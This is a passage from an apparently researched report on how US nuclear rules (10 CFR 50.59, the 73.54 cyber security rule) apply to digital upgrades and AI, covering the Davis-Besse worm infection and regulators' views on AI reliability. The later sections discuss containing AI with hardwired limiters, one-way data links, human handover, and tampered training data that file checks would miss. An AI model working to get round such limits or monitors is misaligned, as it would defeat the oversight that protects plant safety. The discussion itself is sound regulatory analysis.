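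Constellation (2026) put the cost at $167 million. That is about $83 million per reactor, the same as at Oconee, but less after adjusting for fifteen years of inflation. In January 2026 the company planned to install the equipment in phases during upcoming refueling outages, with support from the Department of Energy. It has also asked the NRC to reinstate risk-based limits, first approved for Limerick in 2020, on how long the plant may run with certain equipment out of service.

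### Changes that need no prior approval

Duke had replaced several other control systems at Oconee with digital ones. Power Magazine noted that the upgrades to non-safety systems needed no license change, whereas replacing the protection system did. Under 10 CFR 50.59, whether a change needs a license amendment depends on its effects rather than the type of equipment.

Every plant has a safety analysis report, which describes its design and the accidents it can withstand. A company that wants to change something the report describes needs a license amendment if the change requires new technical specifications, which are the operating limits and test requirements attached to the license. Otherwise, engineers screen the change by asking whether it could adversely affect a function described in the report, or the way the plant performs or controls that function. A change with no adverse effect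 can go ahead. Any other change gets a full evaluation against eight criteria, and if it fails any of them, the company must apply for an amendment.

Suppose a plant has a cooling system with two redundant trains, either of which can remove all the heat. Each train has an analog controller that starts its pump and adjusts its valves. The company wants to replace both controllers with identical digital ones running the same program. The set points stay the same, so the technical specifications do not change. But identical software could defeat the redundancy that the safety analysis relies on, so the change must be evaluated.

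| An amendment is necessary if the change would | Same digital controller in both trains |
|---|---|
| 1. Make an accident more than minimally more frequent | No. This system responds to accidents and does not start them |
| 2. Make a malfunction of important equipment more than minimally more likely | Depends on the reliability of the controller and its software |
| 3. More than minimally worsen the consequences of an accident | No, if one train still works |
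| 4. More than minimally worsen the consequences of a malfunction | No. Losing one train has the same effect as before |
| 5. Create the possibility of a new type of accident | No |
| 6. Create the possibility of a malfunction with a different result | Yes, if the company must consider losing both trains |
| 7. Exceed or alter a design limit for the fuel cladding, coolant system or containment | No, if one train still works |
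| 8. Depart from the plant's established methods of analysis | No. The calculations do not change |

The sixth criterion decides the case. The original safety analysis considered the failure of one controller, which left the other train to do the cooling. A software defect in both controllers could leave the plant with no cooling from this system. That is a different result, unless the safety analysis already covers the loss of both trains, for instance because another system can remove the heat.

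The company may disregard the double failure if it is unlikely enough. The NRC's guidance sets a qualitative threshold. A shared software failure must be much less likely than the single failures in the safety analysis, and about as unlikely as other shared failures that the analysis leaves out, such as maintenance errors. If 1% of a controller's failures had a common cause, then at the failure rates assumed earlier for trip channels, both controllers would fail together about ten times as often from a common cause as from independent failures. But no one can measure whether the share for a particular controller is 1% or 0.01%, so engineers have to argue from other evidence.

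### From NEI 01-01 to the 2018 supplement

Companies have had guidance on how to make that argument since 2001, when a joint task force of the Electric Power Research Institute and the Nuclear Energy Institute wrote NEI 01-01. The NRC endorsed the report in 2002 through a regulatory issue summary, RIS 2002-22, which is a type of document that explains the agency's position to the industry and creates no new requirements.

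The endorsement did not settle how much evidence was needed to disregard a shared software failure. The NRC addressed this on May 31, 2018, in Supplement 1, announced in its *Clarification on Endorsement of Nuclear Energy Institute Guidance in Designing Digital Upgrades*. The supplement took more than three years and more than 50 public meetings, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *NRC Moves to Boost Nuclear Plant Digital Upgrades*.

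Under the supplement, a company qualitatively assesses three things: design features that prevent or limit a shared failure, the quality of the software development process, and operating experience with the same equipment in similar conditions. In the cooling example, a simple controller with a watchdog timer, a disciplined development record and many years of service in comparable plants could pass. The company would document its evaluation, install the controllers and report the change to the NRC in a periodic report, due at least every two years. A complex new controller with no service record probably could not pass. Buying the second train's controller from another manufacturer would remove much of the risk of a shared failure.

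The supplement's qualitative method did not apply to complete replacements of the reactor protection system or the engineered safety features actuation system, the general name for systems like Oconee's safeguards protection. The Nuclear Energy Institute later wrote more detailed instructions for digital changes in Appendix D to its guide NEI 96-07. The NRC endorsed the May 2020 version of the appendix and added provisions of its own.

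### A second replacement at Oconee

A real case similar to the cooling example has since occurred at Oconee. The plant's automatic feedwater isolation system cuts off water to a steam generator if the main steam line breaks. Duke digitized the system in 2002 under a license amendment, but by the 2020s Duke could no longer get spare parts. Smith (2026), in *HIPS Safety I&C Platform*, described how Duke justified a replacement under 50.59 without an amendment. Smith is an executive at Mirion, which makes the new equipment, and the presentation was partly a sales pitch to other plants.

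The replacement uses field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose circuits engineers configure for one task, so no program runs in service. The two channels use different types of chip, from different manufacturers and with different development tools. Duke kept the set points, logic and sensors. Two features still needed evaluation. Relays added between the chips and the old equipment introduced a new way to fail, and engineers had written the logic for both types of chip in the same high-level language, so a mistake in that common source could reach both channels. Duke concluded that a shared failure was sufficiently unlikely, partly because the chips were different and the communications were independent. In June 2026 Smith expected the first system to ship in September and be installed at Unit 1 before the end of the year.

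Before it could use the qualitative method, Duke had to show in a paper that feedwater isolation was outside the protection and safeguards systems and was not of high safety significance.

### The November 2026 draft

The Nuclear Energy Institute had asked the NRC to drop that exclusion as part of a campaign set out in its *Accelerating NRC Reform* (2025). A draft revision of RIS 2002-22 and its supplement would do so (Federal Register document number 2026-23629, docket number NRC-2026-5248). According to an AI-assisted news summary, Headwaters Wire's *NRC seeks comment on draft revisions to digital upgrade licensing guidance* (2026), the draft removes wording that companies had read as barring them from modifying or replacing protection and safety actuation systems under 50.59. The NRC says the wording "gave a mistaken impression" of a restriction. The draft also clarifies that the qualitative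 assessment is meant for software common-cause failure. Comments are due 30 days after the notice's publication on November 20, so the 2018 text still stands.

The NRC is right about the law. The eight criteria apply to all of a plant's equipment, and a regulatory issue summary cannot add a ninth. In practice, though, the exclusion did limit companies. A protection system with the same software in every channel has to get past the second and sixth criteria, and a company has little hope of doing that on its own without an accepted method for showing that shared failure is unlikely. Duke treated the exclusion as binding. Removing it would open a route that few companies would have risked before.

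Changes made under 50.59 do not go through NRC review before installation. The company's engineers make the decision, and NRC inspectors may examine it later. At Oconee, NRC reviewers questioned the diversity analysis, the two-way communication between safety and non-safety systems, and the software testing while Duke could still change its plans. A company's own checks, even independent ones, can miss a defect, as happened with the Turkey Point sequencers.

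Prior review has drawbacks as well. Limerick's took more than three years, and an old analog system may become less safe in that time as parts wear out and manufacturers stop supporting them. The Oconee reviewers also missed the testing problem. The industry goes further and argues that a digital common-cause failure during a design-basis accident is not a credible risk. This argument is less convincing, because an accident can supply the inputs that expose a dormant defect, as a real emergency signal would have done at Turkey Point.

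The largest projects would need a license amendment even if the NRC adopts the draft. Limerick's amendments rewrote the technical specifications, which 50.59 never allows a company to do alone, and merging several systems into one makes it more likely that a malfunction will have a different result, which the sixth criterion is meant to catch. The draft would help most with a replacement that keeps the old channels, set points and test requirements, and uses different technology in different channels. For such a replacement, an amendment would add little safety if the company did its analysis well, but the NRC would have no assurance beforehand that it had.

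The eight criteria may matter less for some new reactors. In June 2026 the NRC (2026) endorsed a risk-based alternative for plants licensed through a particular risk-informed method.

### A trained model under the eight criteria

Section 50.59 does not mention AI or software, so the same requirements would apply to a trained model as to a relay. NRC rules require the technical specifications to include the settings at which automatic protection acts. A company that replaced its reactor trip settings with a neural network would have to change the specifications, so it would need a license amendment regardless of the eight criteria. The November draft does not change this.

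In the cooling example, a company could keep its technical specifications and put the same trained model in both controllers, but the change would do poorly in the qualitative assessment. The model would have little operating experience in nuclear plants, and a good development process would be weak evidence of how it handles untested conditions. The NRC's guidance on safety-related digital devices is also an obstacle. The draft *Criteria for Programmable Digital Devices in Safety-Related Systems of Nuclear Power Plants* (2022) calls for systems whose output engineers can determine through "known relationships" between the system's states and the required responses. A frozen model's repeatable output satisfies part of that definition, but engineers know the relationships inside the model only in the sense that they can run it and observe the output. Implementing the model in a gate array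 would fix its timing but wouldn't solve this problem.

A narrower use might pass. The company could use the model to adjust pump speed in one train, leave a conventional controller in the other, and add a simple hardwired limit that runs the model-controlled pump at full speed whenever the water gets too hot. The worst result of a model failure would then be the loss of one train, which the safety analysis already covers. The company would still have to show that the change made this loss at most minimally more likely, and its case would depend mostly on the hardwired limit. If the argument held, the company could install the model without prior NRC approval, and the NRC might first learn of it from an inspector or from the next two-yearly report.

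## The NRC cyber security rule and critical digital assets

A company that has shown its software to be reliable must still protect it from intruders. The NRC's cyber security rule, 10 CFR 73.54, dates from 2009. Six years earlier, an untargeted computer worm had reached the network of an Ohio nuclear plant.

### The Slammer worm at Davis-Besse

On January 25, 2003, the Slammer worm spread across the internet through a flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server 2000 database software. Every infected server sent 376-byte packets to random addresses, and any vulnerable server that received one started doing the same.

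FirstEnergy, which ran the Davis-Besse plant, had a corporate firewall that blocked the port the worm used. But a consultant who supplied software to the company had connected a dedicated data line to the corporate network behind the firewall. According to an NRC (2003) information notice to reactor owners, the worm spread from the consultant's infected server through this line to the corporate network, and from there to the plant's network. The flood of packets stopped the plant's computers from communicating with each other. By 4:50 p.m. operators had lost the safety parameter display system, which collects readings they would use to judge the reactor's condition in an accident. It was out for almost five hours. By 5:13 p.m. they had also lost the plant process computer, which was out for just over six hours.

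The worm did not affect the control and protection systems. *US warns nuke plants of worm threat* (Poulsen, 2003) reported that the reactor had been offline since early 2002, when workers found a hole in the reactor head, and that an analog backup to the safety display kept working. CBS News' *Nuke Plants Get Internet Warning* noted that neither of the lost systems formally counted as safety equipment. At a running plant, the same failure would have left operators with less information during an accident that evening.

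Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier, but the plant's computer engineers did not know about it. The NRC had also warned reactor owners in a February 2002 security order about outside connections that bypass network protection, but FirstEnergy's information technology staff dealt with the order without telling the plant's computer engineers. After the infection, the company documented its outside connections, put a firewall between the plant and corporate networks, and set up a process for reviewing patches.

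The NRC said at the time, in a statement Poulsen quoted, that its regulations already required safety-related systems to be "isolated or have send-only communication with other systems". That requirement worked at Davis-Besse, but it did not cover the two systems that failed.

### From plant functions to critical digital assets

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the NRC imposed its first cyber security measures by order. In 2007 it added cyber attack to the design basis threat, its description of the threats a plant must be able to defend against. The others are physical assault, insiders, and vehicle bombs on land and water.

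Section 73.54 followed in March 2009. It requires "high assurance" of adequate protection against cyber attack for computers and networks associated with

- safety-related and important-to-safety functions
- security functions
- emergency preparedness, including offsite communications
- support systems whose compromise would harm safety, security or emergency preparedness.

Because the rule doesn't list specific devices, each company analyzes its own plant, starting with the systems that perform or support these functions. For each digital device in those systems, engineers ask whether an attacker could harm the function by corrupting data or software, blocking access, or disrupting the device's operation. If so, the device is a critical digital asset, and the company must protect it.

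The rule covers devices that could cause harm indirectly. A handheld calibration device controls nothing in the reactor, but technicians may use the same one on all four channels of a trip system. An attacker who corrupted it could put the same wrong setting into every channel, causing a common-cause failure.

In October 2010 the NRC decided that the rule also covers the balance of plant, meaning the turbine, the generator and other equipment outside the reactor systems, if a cyber compromise of that equipment could directly or indirectly affect reactivity. Without that decision, the equipment would have come under NERC's CIP standards for the grid. In 2015 the NRC and FERC signed an agreement on how each would use its authority at nuclear plants.

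Each company describes its measures in a cyber security plan. The NRC approves the plan, and the company's license requires it to follow the plan. The company may revise the plan without NRC approval only if the change does not make the plan less effective.

### Levels and one-way links

The rule requires defense in depth against cyber attack but does not prescribe a network design. Regulatory Guide 5.71, which the NRC first issued in January 2010, describes a design with five levels. The public internet is at Level 0, the corporate network is near the bottom, and the assets that matter most to safety and security are at Level 4. Data may flow from Level 4 to Level 3 and from Level 3 to Level 2, but not the other way. A device on a lower level may not start communication with one on a higher level.

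NEI 08-09, the Nuclear Energy Institute's template for companies' cyber security plans, relies on the same principle. The most important assets sit behind either an air gap, meaning they have no network connection to the levels below, or a device that lets data out but not in.

Such a device, often called a data diode, typically has a light source on the protected side and a light sensor on the other, with an optical fiber between them. An intruder cannot reverse the flow by changing a setting, because no transmitter points inward. A firewall is software that filters traffic, and its owner can misconfigure it. A one-way link between Davis-Besse's corporate and plant networks would have stopped Slammer, provided no other connection bypassed it.

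Plants still have to bring in new software and data. Under Regulatory Guide 5.71, staff do this through a documented process that checks whatever moves from a lower security level to a higher one. Portable media are the weak point, and one commenter on the rule's scope warned the NRC that a well-meaning employee could connect an infected drive to an isolated system.

On paper, a company may propose another design that meets the rule, and the NRC may accept it. But once a company has committed to one-way links in its plan, it cannot replace them with a two-way connection without NRC approval unless the plan remains just as effective, which would be hard to argue.

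### Remote models and models on site

One-way links let a remote AI monitor a plant but not control it. Suppose a vendor wants a model on its own servers to regulate a plant's feedwater. Feedwater flow affects reactivity, so its digital controls are within the scope of the rule. The plant can send readings out through the one-way link, and the model can calculate a better valve position, but it cannot send the command back. The vendor could show its recommendation on an office computer, and an engineer could telephone the control room, where an operator would decide what to do.

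This arrangement is Level 2 on the NRC's notional scale of autonomy. A remote model cannot reach Level 3 while the link stays one-way, no matter how good its decisions are.

Frequent updates are also a problem because plant staff would have to check each new version of a model, carry it across the boundary and install it, perhaps every week. Section 73.54 itself, not just the guidance, requires a company to evaluate modifications to its critical digital assets before making them. A model that keeps learning from plant data changes continually, so engineers could not evaluate each change first. The company could seek approval for the learning process as a whole, but it would need to show that nothing the model might learn could weaken the plant's protection. A frozen model that the company replaces at refueling outages fits the rule much better.

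Isolation also has a drawback, because software behind a one-way link cannot fetch its own security patches. The unpatched server at Davis-Besse shows what can happen when staff overlook a patch.

An AI agent on a protected level cannot search outside databases or call services on other companies' computers, because both require a two-way connection. It can still exchange data with equipment on the same level, subject to separate requirements that keep protection systems independent of ordinary controls.

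These restrictions largely do not apply to a model that runs entirely on site. The NRC explained in *Protection of Digital Computer and Communication Systems and Networks* (2021) that companies may buy any digital system that lets them comply with its requirements and that federal law does not prohibit, as long as they protect the critical digital assets in it. A company could therefore install a model on a server inside the plant and control access to it as it would for any other critical digital asset. Section 73.54 would not stop the model from operating equipment, but the policy on common-cause failure, the tests for plant changes or the staffing rules might.

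Cyber security checks were not designed for trained models. Staff can scan a model file for malware and compare its checksum with the vendor's to confirm that nobody altered the file in transit. Neither check would reveal that tampered training data had caused the model to respond badly to one rare combination of readings.

Under the NRC's access rules, people with administrative control over a plant's protected networks need a criminal and credit history review at least every three years and a psychological reassessment every five. An AI agent with administrator rights could do the same work, but these checks would be meaningless for it. The company running the plant would have to rely on technical limits instead, such as narrow permissions and a person's approval for each change.

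### The dispute over scope

Companies soon found that the rule covered far more equipment than they or the NRC had expected. In *Petition to Amend 10 CFR 73.54*, Pietrangelo (2014) asked the NRC on behalf of the Nuclear Energy Institute to narrow the rule. Each plant had identified hundreds to thousands of critical digital assets. In an industry comparison, fewer than 10% of these were associated with safety-related functions and fewer than 1% had any connection to radiological sabotage, the deliberate release of radiation that the rule exists to prevent. The rest included fax machines, pagers, and calculators that emergency planners used.

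Pietrangelo proposed that the rule cover only systems necessary to prevent significant core damage or sabotage of spent fuel, along with those whose failure would cause a reactor scram. Security, emergency preparedness and support systems would no longer have their own categories. This would match the plant's other defenses, since barriers against vehicle bombs protect only the people and equipment needed to prevent core damage and spent fuel sabotage. He also objected that the NRC had added the four-part list to the final rule in 2009 without inviting comment on it.

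By March 2014, 24 NRC inspections had found 33 violations related to identifying or protecting assets. Pietrangelo took these as a sign that companies could not tell what the rule covered. The violations also help to explain the long lists of assets, since a company risked a violation by leaving out a device but only paid more by including too many. After the NRC reviewed its program in 2019, Morgan Lewis' *NRC Completes Power Reactor Cyber Security Program Assessment* (2019) listed past inspections and overly broad definitions among the reasons companies and others gave for the long lists.

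The NRC received 19 comments on the petition, 15 in support and 2 opposed, but denied it. The NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2021) shows that all three commissioners approved the denial, which the agency published in August 2021, seven years after the petition.

The NRC answered that its 2006 proposal had already covered computer systems whose compromise would harm safety, security or emergency preparedness, so the final wording was a clarification. It also argued that an attacker can use a device that cannot damage the core as a path to one that can. It wanted to protect emergency communications because they limit the harm after a successful attack.

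Davis-Besse supports the argument about paths. The worm came in through a consultant's server that controlled nothing at the plant. The petition's wording would probably have excluded the two systems the worm disabled, because they only displayed information and their loss would not by itself cause a scram. Two commenters even named the plant process computer as a system the rule should not cover. The NRC replied that whether the rule covered it depended on each plant's own analysis. Pietrangelo expected companies to protect the excluded equipment anyway as prudent business practice, but FirstEnergy's ordinary practice in 2003 had missed both the data line and the patch.

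The industry had the better argument on cost. The NRC admitted that its 2009 analysis had underestimated the cost of the rule and that there were far more critical digital assets than it had estimated. It blamed companies for identifying assets too cautiously and preferred to fix the problem through guidance. The Nuclear Energy Institute revised its document NEI 13-10 so that a company can apply a minimum set of controls to less important assets and concentrate on those whose compromise would do more damage. A company also need not add controls where existing ones protect an asset.

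The NRC therefore kept the rule's scope and reduced the work needed to comply. For AI, the broad scope matters most for advisory equipment. A model that analyzes readings for operators or emergency planners could be a critical digital asset even if it cannot move a valve, but the petition's wording would often have excluded it.

### The June 2026 proposal

On June 26, 2026, the NRC proposed a rule called "Modernizing Security Requirements" as part of its response to Executive Order 14300, which directs the agency to speed up reactor licensing. Most of the 253-page proposal concerns other kinds of security, but one part would change the cyber requirements.

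The NRC would revise Regulatory Guide 5.71 to remove about 19% of its controls, focusing the guide on safety and security instead of what the agency calls "general cybersecurity hygiene". Companies could also take credit for good practices they already follow that are not in the guide. The NRC's explanation does not list the controls it would drop or mention one-way links. Because the guide is not binding, the cut would not change an operating plant's approved plan unless the company revised it.

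The proposal would also end the separate cyber event reports that 10 CFR 73.77 has required since 2015. That section covers attacks that harmed safety, security or emergency functions and some that could have done so. According to the NRC, no company has ever reported under it. Companies have instead used the general procedures for reporting safety and security events. Under the proposal, they would use only those procedures, and the function affected would determine which one applies.

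Nobody has used the reporting rule, so it is easy to give up, but the change could make near misses harder to see. If staff stop an attack before it harms any equipment, there is no affected function to determine which reporting category it belongs in. If a cyber attack shuts down a pump, the report might look like one for an ordinary equipment failure. Davis-Besse gives some reason for caution. Poulsen found that the NRC learned of the infection there from a FirstEnergy official's e-mail in April 2003 and did not acknowledge it publicly until about seven months after it happened.

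The most consequential change for new plants is that applicants under the NRC's older licensing regulations, Parts 50 and 52, could follow either 73.54 or 73.110, which the NRC wrote for reactors under its newer Part 53. Section 73.110 bases its requirements on the harm an attack could cause. The NRC's *Staff Discussion of Cyber Security* (2021), an early draft of 73.110 with the staff's reasons, shows how the section's scope differs from that of 73.54 and from what the industry requested in 2014.

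| | 73.54 today | 2014 petition | 73.110, 2021 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | All safety-related and important-to-safety functions | Systems necessary to prevent significant core damage and spent fuel sabotage | Functions that keep a radiological release below set offsite doses |
| Balance of plant | Equipment that could affect reactivity | Equipment whose failure would cause a scram | Only if it meets the dose test |
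| Security | All security functions | Only as necessary to prevent core damage and spent fuel sabotage | Digital assets that the company uses for physical security |
| Emergency preparedness | Included | No separate category | No separate category |
| Degree of assurance | High | High | Reasonable |

Under the draft, a small reactor that could not exceed the dose limits even after a successful attack would need to protect few digital assets for safety reasons. Its owner could more easily justify a two-way connection to a remote AI, but would still have to protect the computers that support the plant's physical security. A large conventional reactor would gain much less, because attackers who disabled its cooling could cause a large radioactive release. Operating plants would remain under 73.54.

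The proposal also covers safeguards information, the sensitive details of how a plant defends itself. Companies can currently store and process it only on standalone computers. The NRC would let staff view it from networked computers through a virtual desktop, with security controls on the system that holds it. This could make it easier to design a plant's security with AI tools, which today would have to run on an isolated machine.

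The proposal is not yet final. In February, the NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026) listed November 23, 2026 as the publication date for the final rule. By September the date had moved to January 12, 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026). In late October, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations that the NRC had completed under Executive Order 14300.

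Public debate about the proposal has mostly ignored its cyber provisions. NRC Chairman Ho Nieh, in a statement issued with the proposal, defended the whole package as a way to focus on credible risks and remove unnecessary burden. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which promotes advanced reactors, also supports it in general terms, and McGuire summarized the group's comment without mentioning cyber security. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes*, Lyman objected to the physical security provisions, citing the radiation releases that the proposal would tolerate after a terrorist attack and the reliance on local police.

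The comments on the 2014 petition address the cyber questions more directly, though they predate the proposal. Supporters of the petition wanted companies to spend less on assets with little bearing on safety, which is also the NRC's reason for cutting controls. Two opponents thought Regulatory Guide 5.71 already neglected weaknesses that attackers could exploit, so they would have had reason to resist a shorter list of controls. But one opponent also complained that the guide focused too much on information technology and too little on how engineers protect control systems. Dropping controls designed for office IT would partly address that complaint if the NRC keeps those that protect the equipment itself.

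## What nuclear regulators have concluded about AI

None of the requirements described so far mentions AI. In June 2023 the NRC began assessing whether its regulations and guidance were adequate for AI, and in October 2024 it released the resulting report by the Southwest Research Institute, *Regulatory Framework Gap Assessment for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Applications*. According to the NRC's summary, the report found the framework "generally sufficient", though more guidance would help in some areas.

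### The gap assessment

The institute began with regulatory guides, which describe acceptable ways to meet a regulation, because they are often more detailed than the regulations. According to Nuclear Engineering International, it asked whether someone could use AI within each guide's scope, whether the wording was flexible enough to allow it, and whether the guide would help a reviewer evaluate the AI. It examined more than 500 guides and found potential gaps in 71 of them, which it sorted into eight categories. It then searched the regulations for conflicts of the kind the guides had revealed.

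| Category | Where AI fits the guides badly |
|---|---|
| Implied manual actions | The wording assumes that an operator or technician does the task |
| Special computations | Reviewers get little help in judging a calculation by a trained model |
| Preoperational and initial testing | Lists of systems to test before startup may omit AI |
| Habitability under autonomous operation | Methods for protecting the control room assume that people are in it |
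| Periodic testing, monitoring and reporting | The wording assumes that staff carry out the recurring checks |
| Software for safety-related applications | The advice suits AI but leaves out some of its risks |
| Radiation safety support | Certain tasks belong to certified professionals |
| Training and human factors | It is unclear what operators should still learn if AI runs some of the controls |

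A regulatory guide can imply that a task is manual, for example by describing a technician who walks to a pump, reads a gauge and writes down the pressure. A camera and an image-reading model could do the same job, and the underlying regulation would probably not prohibit this, because most NRC requirements specify that a task must be done without specifying who does it. The guide describes only one acceptable method, so the company running the plant could propose the camera and justify it. It could not use the same argument to let a model move the control rods, because the license reserves the reactor's controls for licensed operators.

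More of the 71 guides fall under periodic testing than under any other category. The institute was concerned with AI that does this testing, for instance by continuously comparing redundant channels instead of waiting for a technician to check each one. Testing a model that is itself in service is a different problem. Repeating the same test every few months will catch a relay wearing out, but a frozen model will keep passing it even if new sensors or a new fuel design have made its training data obsolete. A useful test would need recent readings from the plant, with answers that engineers had worked out independently of the model.

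The institute judged the guides on safety-related software adequate for AI in what they covered, but wanted them to address whether the training data represent enough of the plant's possible conditions. It also wanted fail-safe features that ordinary software seldom needs, so that the system can detect readings very different from its training data, detect its own anomalous outputs, and stop errors from spreading.

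The habitability guides describe how to keep radiation low and the air breathable in a control room during an accident. If no one worked there, the same measures would protect the electronics, and the institute suggested the guidance could be rewritten to focus on protecting equipment. But for a water-cooled reactor, Criterion 19 requires a control room from which people can operate the plant. A revised guide could not remove that requirement, so a company would need the NRC to accept a departure from it.

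The institute found that the regulations restrict the method in two places. Models of a reactor's emergency core cooling and of the fracture toughness of its steel, meaning the steel's resistance to cracking, must be based on physics and have particular attributes, so a company cannot simply replace either with a neural network trained on past results. Both restrictions apply to engineering analysis, and neither prevents AI from operating equipment.

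"Generally sufficient" is therefore a narrower finding than it sounds. The institute was looking for text that would conflict with AI or leave reviewers without guidance, not judging whether any particular AI could meet the requirements. Criterion 21 requires a protection system to be highly reliable and testable. Its wording allows a neural network as readily as a relay, but it is difficult to produce evidence that a neural network meets the requirement.

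### Why regulators cannot put a number on AI failure

In September 2024 the NRC, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) and the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) jointly published a set of principles, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. It is neither a requirement nor official guidance in any of the three countries, but it is the clearest statement of their technical staff's concerns. The regulators wrote that nobody yet had a way to calculate how likely an AI component is to fail, which makes it hard to trust one with any function that needs a stated level of integrity.

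Nuclear regulators gave several reasons why the safety of AI systems is hard to establish. Engineers cannot yet trace how an AI system's output follows from its inputs, which makes it hard to find the cause of a failure. Many checks used on conventional software may not find all the errors in an AI system. A system that keeps learning can make earlier test results obsolete. Most AI systems are so complex that testing alone gives no significant assurance of their safety.

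A developer can of course measure a model's error rate on test data. If a model handles 10,000 test cases without a mistake, the standard statistical bound is that it fails on fewer than about 3 in 10,000 cases of the same kind, with 95% confidence. The trouble is in the words "of the same kind". Let q be the share of real demands that differ from anything in the tests, and suppose nobody knows how the model behaves on those. After n tests without a failure, the most that anyone can claim is

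failure rate ≤ (1 − q) × 3/n + q.

If q is 1%, the bound is about 1% after 10,000 tests and still about 1% after a billion. More testing cannot lower the bound below q, and nobody can measure q for accidents that have never happened. Conventional software has the same weakness in principle, but its designers can keep it simple enough to reason about untested inputs, as they do with a fixed set point.

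Regulators wrote that design and analysis techniques might in time verify AI for uses where failure has serious consequences, but that developers would have to demonstrate those techniques clearly. Some already exist in a limited form. For smaller neural networks, software can prove that the output will stay within a stated range for every input in another stated range. Such a proof is useful for a limit on valve movement, but it cannot establish that the model has correctly recognized an accident, because nobody can write down in advance exactly which combinations of readings count as one. Researchers are also working on reliability analysis for control systems that contain machine learning. In their own exercises in 2025 and 2026, regulators still treated validation and the measurement of uncertainty as unfinished work.

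### Conventional equipment around the AI

Because they could not rely on a numerical estimate of the AI's reliability, the three regulators focused on the equipment around it. They sorted uses of AI by the potential consequences of a failure and by how far the AI acts without a person, dividing the NRC's autonomy levels into two halves for the second criterion. The hardest cases combine serious potential consequences with high autonomy, and the regulators give AI-optimized control and protection algorithms as an example. People might be able to check the output of such a system in principle, but not in the time available, so either the AI has to work properly or something more robust has to contain its failure.

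AI uses that seem low-stakes can still affect reactor safety. The regulators described an AI that reads maintenance data for a plant's turbine and decides which jobs staff can skip. If it skips too much, the turbine trips more often, and each turbine trip can trip the reactor. Suppose reactor trips rise from one a year to two, and the protection system fails once in 100,000 demands, the figure used earlier for channels with a shared defect. An unprotected event then becomes twice as likely, even though the AI does not act on the protection system.

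The regulators suggested using conventional systems to limit the inputs and outputs of AI that influences equipment. If every output the limits allow is safe, the plant can depend on the limits instead of the model. They also recommended isolating the AI from other systems, monitoring both the model and the plant, and building from small, single-purpose modules so that engineers can trace a fault to its source and keep it from affecting the rest. They favored the simplest possible technology because engineers can analyze how it fails. They wrote that in many applications this may mean using simple technology alongside the AI so that unknown failures cause no harm. They added that AI may be the wrong choice where it would needlessly complicate a straightforward system.

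A model might adjust a feedwater valve to keep a steam generator's water level steady. A conventional controller calculates its own valve position, and a simple limiter keeps the model's setting within 3 percentage points of it. If a sensor reading falls outside the range in the training data, or the water level leaves a set band, the limiter disconnects the model and the conventional controller takes over. The company can therefore assume that the model's worst output is at the edge of the permitted range.

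The model's error rate still matters because it determines how often the plant needs the limiter. If the limiter fails on 1 demand in 1,000, for reasons unconnected with the model, then one serious model error a year leads to an uncaught error about every thousand years, while one a week leads to an uncaught error about every 19 years. Errors that the limiter catches do no harm and are frequent enough to count, so the company can estimate the error rate from operating records. This estimate is a practical substitute for the missing failure probability, as long as the model's errors during an accident resemble those on an ordinary day.

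The regulators acknowledged that the approach has limits. In some uses, conventional technology may be unable to step in effectively, and in some the consequences may be so severe that AI would be very hard to justify. A valve that must open in one accident and stay shut in another has no permanently safe range, so its limiter would have to identify which accident was happening, which was the task assigned to the model. A limiter can also restrict the model so tightly that it hardly improves on the controller it replaced.

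A person limits an AI less effectively than a circuit does. Operators can memorize the logic of today's equipment and notice when it malfunctions. With AI, they may distrust every recommendation, or they may stop checking because the system is nearly always right, in which case they no longer serve as a backup. The regulators asked designers to decide how control passes from the AI to a person, how either would recognize that a handover is needed, and when control may return to the AI.

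Models can also perform worse when they are moved to a new location. The regulators described a company that has trained a computer vision system to spot fires in an auxiliary building and wants to use it in a room with safety-related equipment. The model may miss fires there because the conditions differ from those in its training data, so the company would have to treat the move as a new application.

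Nuclear regulators saw cases where an imperfect AI would be worth using. A robot that handles radioactive material in a sealed glove box might occasionally damage the box, but if that risk is negligible compared with the radiation dose workers would avoid, the owner could justify using the robot without a precise failure rate.

### Could two models back each other up?

US policy on shared software faults gives credit for diversity and does not rule out a trained model as the second program. A company might therefore try to avoid the conventional equipment by running two different models and acting only when both agree, or letting either one trip the reactor. It would have to show that the models do not fail together.

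Suppose each model misses 1 accident in 1,000. If their failures were independent, both would miss the same accident 1 time in a million. If the second model misses 30% of the accidents that the first one misses, the pair fails 3 times in 10,000, which is only about three times better than one model alone. The important figure is the share of the first model's misses that the second also misses. To show with 95% confidence that this share is below 1%, the company needs about 300 accidents that the first model missed, and the second must have caught all of them. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, finding those 300 requires about 300,000 realistic cases.

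The test cases would have to come from a simulator, and testing both models on the simulator they were trained on would not reveal the errors they share. Better models do not necessarily solve this, because as two models improve, they stop making careless errors, and the failures that remain may be concentrated in the same few difficult situations. The programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment behaved similarly. Correlation between two models' errors on general knowledge questions, or any other easily tested task, would be only indirect evidence of how often they would fail together when monitoring a reactor.

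The three regulators left some room for using one AI system to check another. In their example of a control room adviser, the second system would provide some confidence in how the first could fail. They listed conventional systems, to which existing standards fully apply, as the alternative. They also noted that several reactors may run the same AI, which creates a risk of common-cause failure that a second channel cannot address. The NRC's diversity analysis looks at one facility at a time, so a flawed model update that a vendor sent to ten plants could pass all ten analyses and still trip ten reactors in a week. That would be a problem for the grid even if every reactor shut down safely.

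### The OECD laboratory

Nuclear regulators have mostly had no real applications of this kind to review, so some are working through a hypothetical case with reactor owners and technology companies. The Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), part of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), runs this project, called RegLab. Sefta and Smeatham (2025), in *International Regulatory Sandbox*, trace it to a British pilot in 2023 and an international one in 2024. They stress that it offers no short cut through licensing and does not endorse any product.

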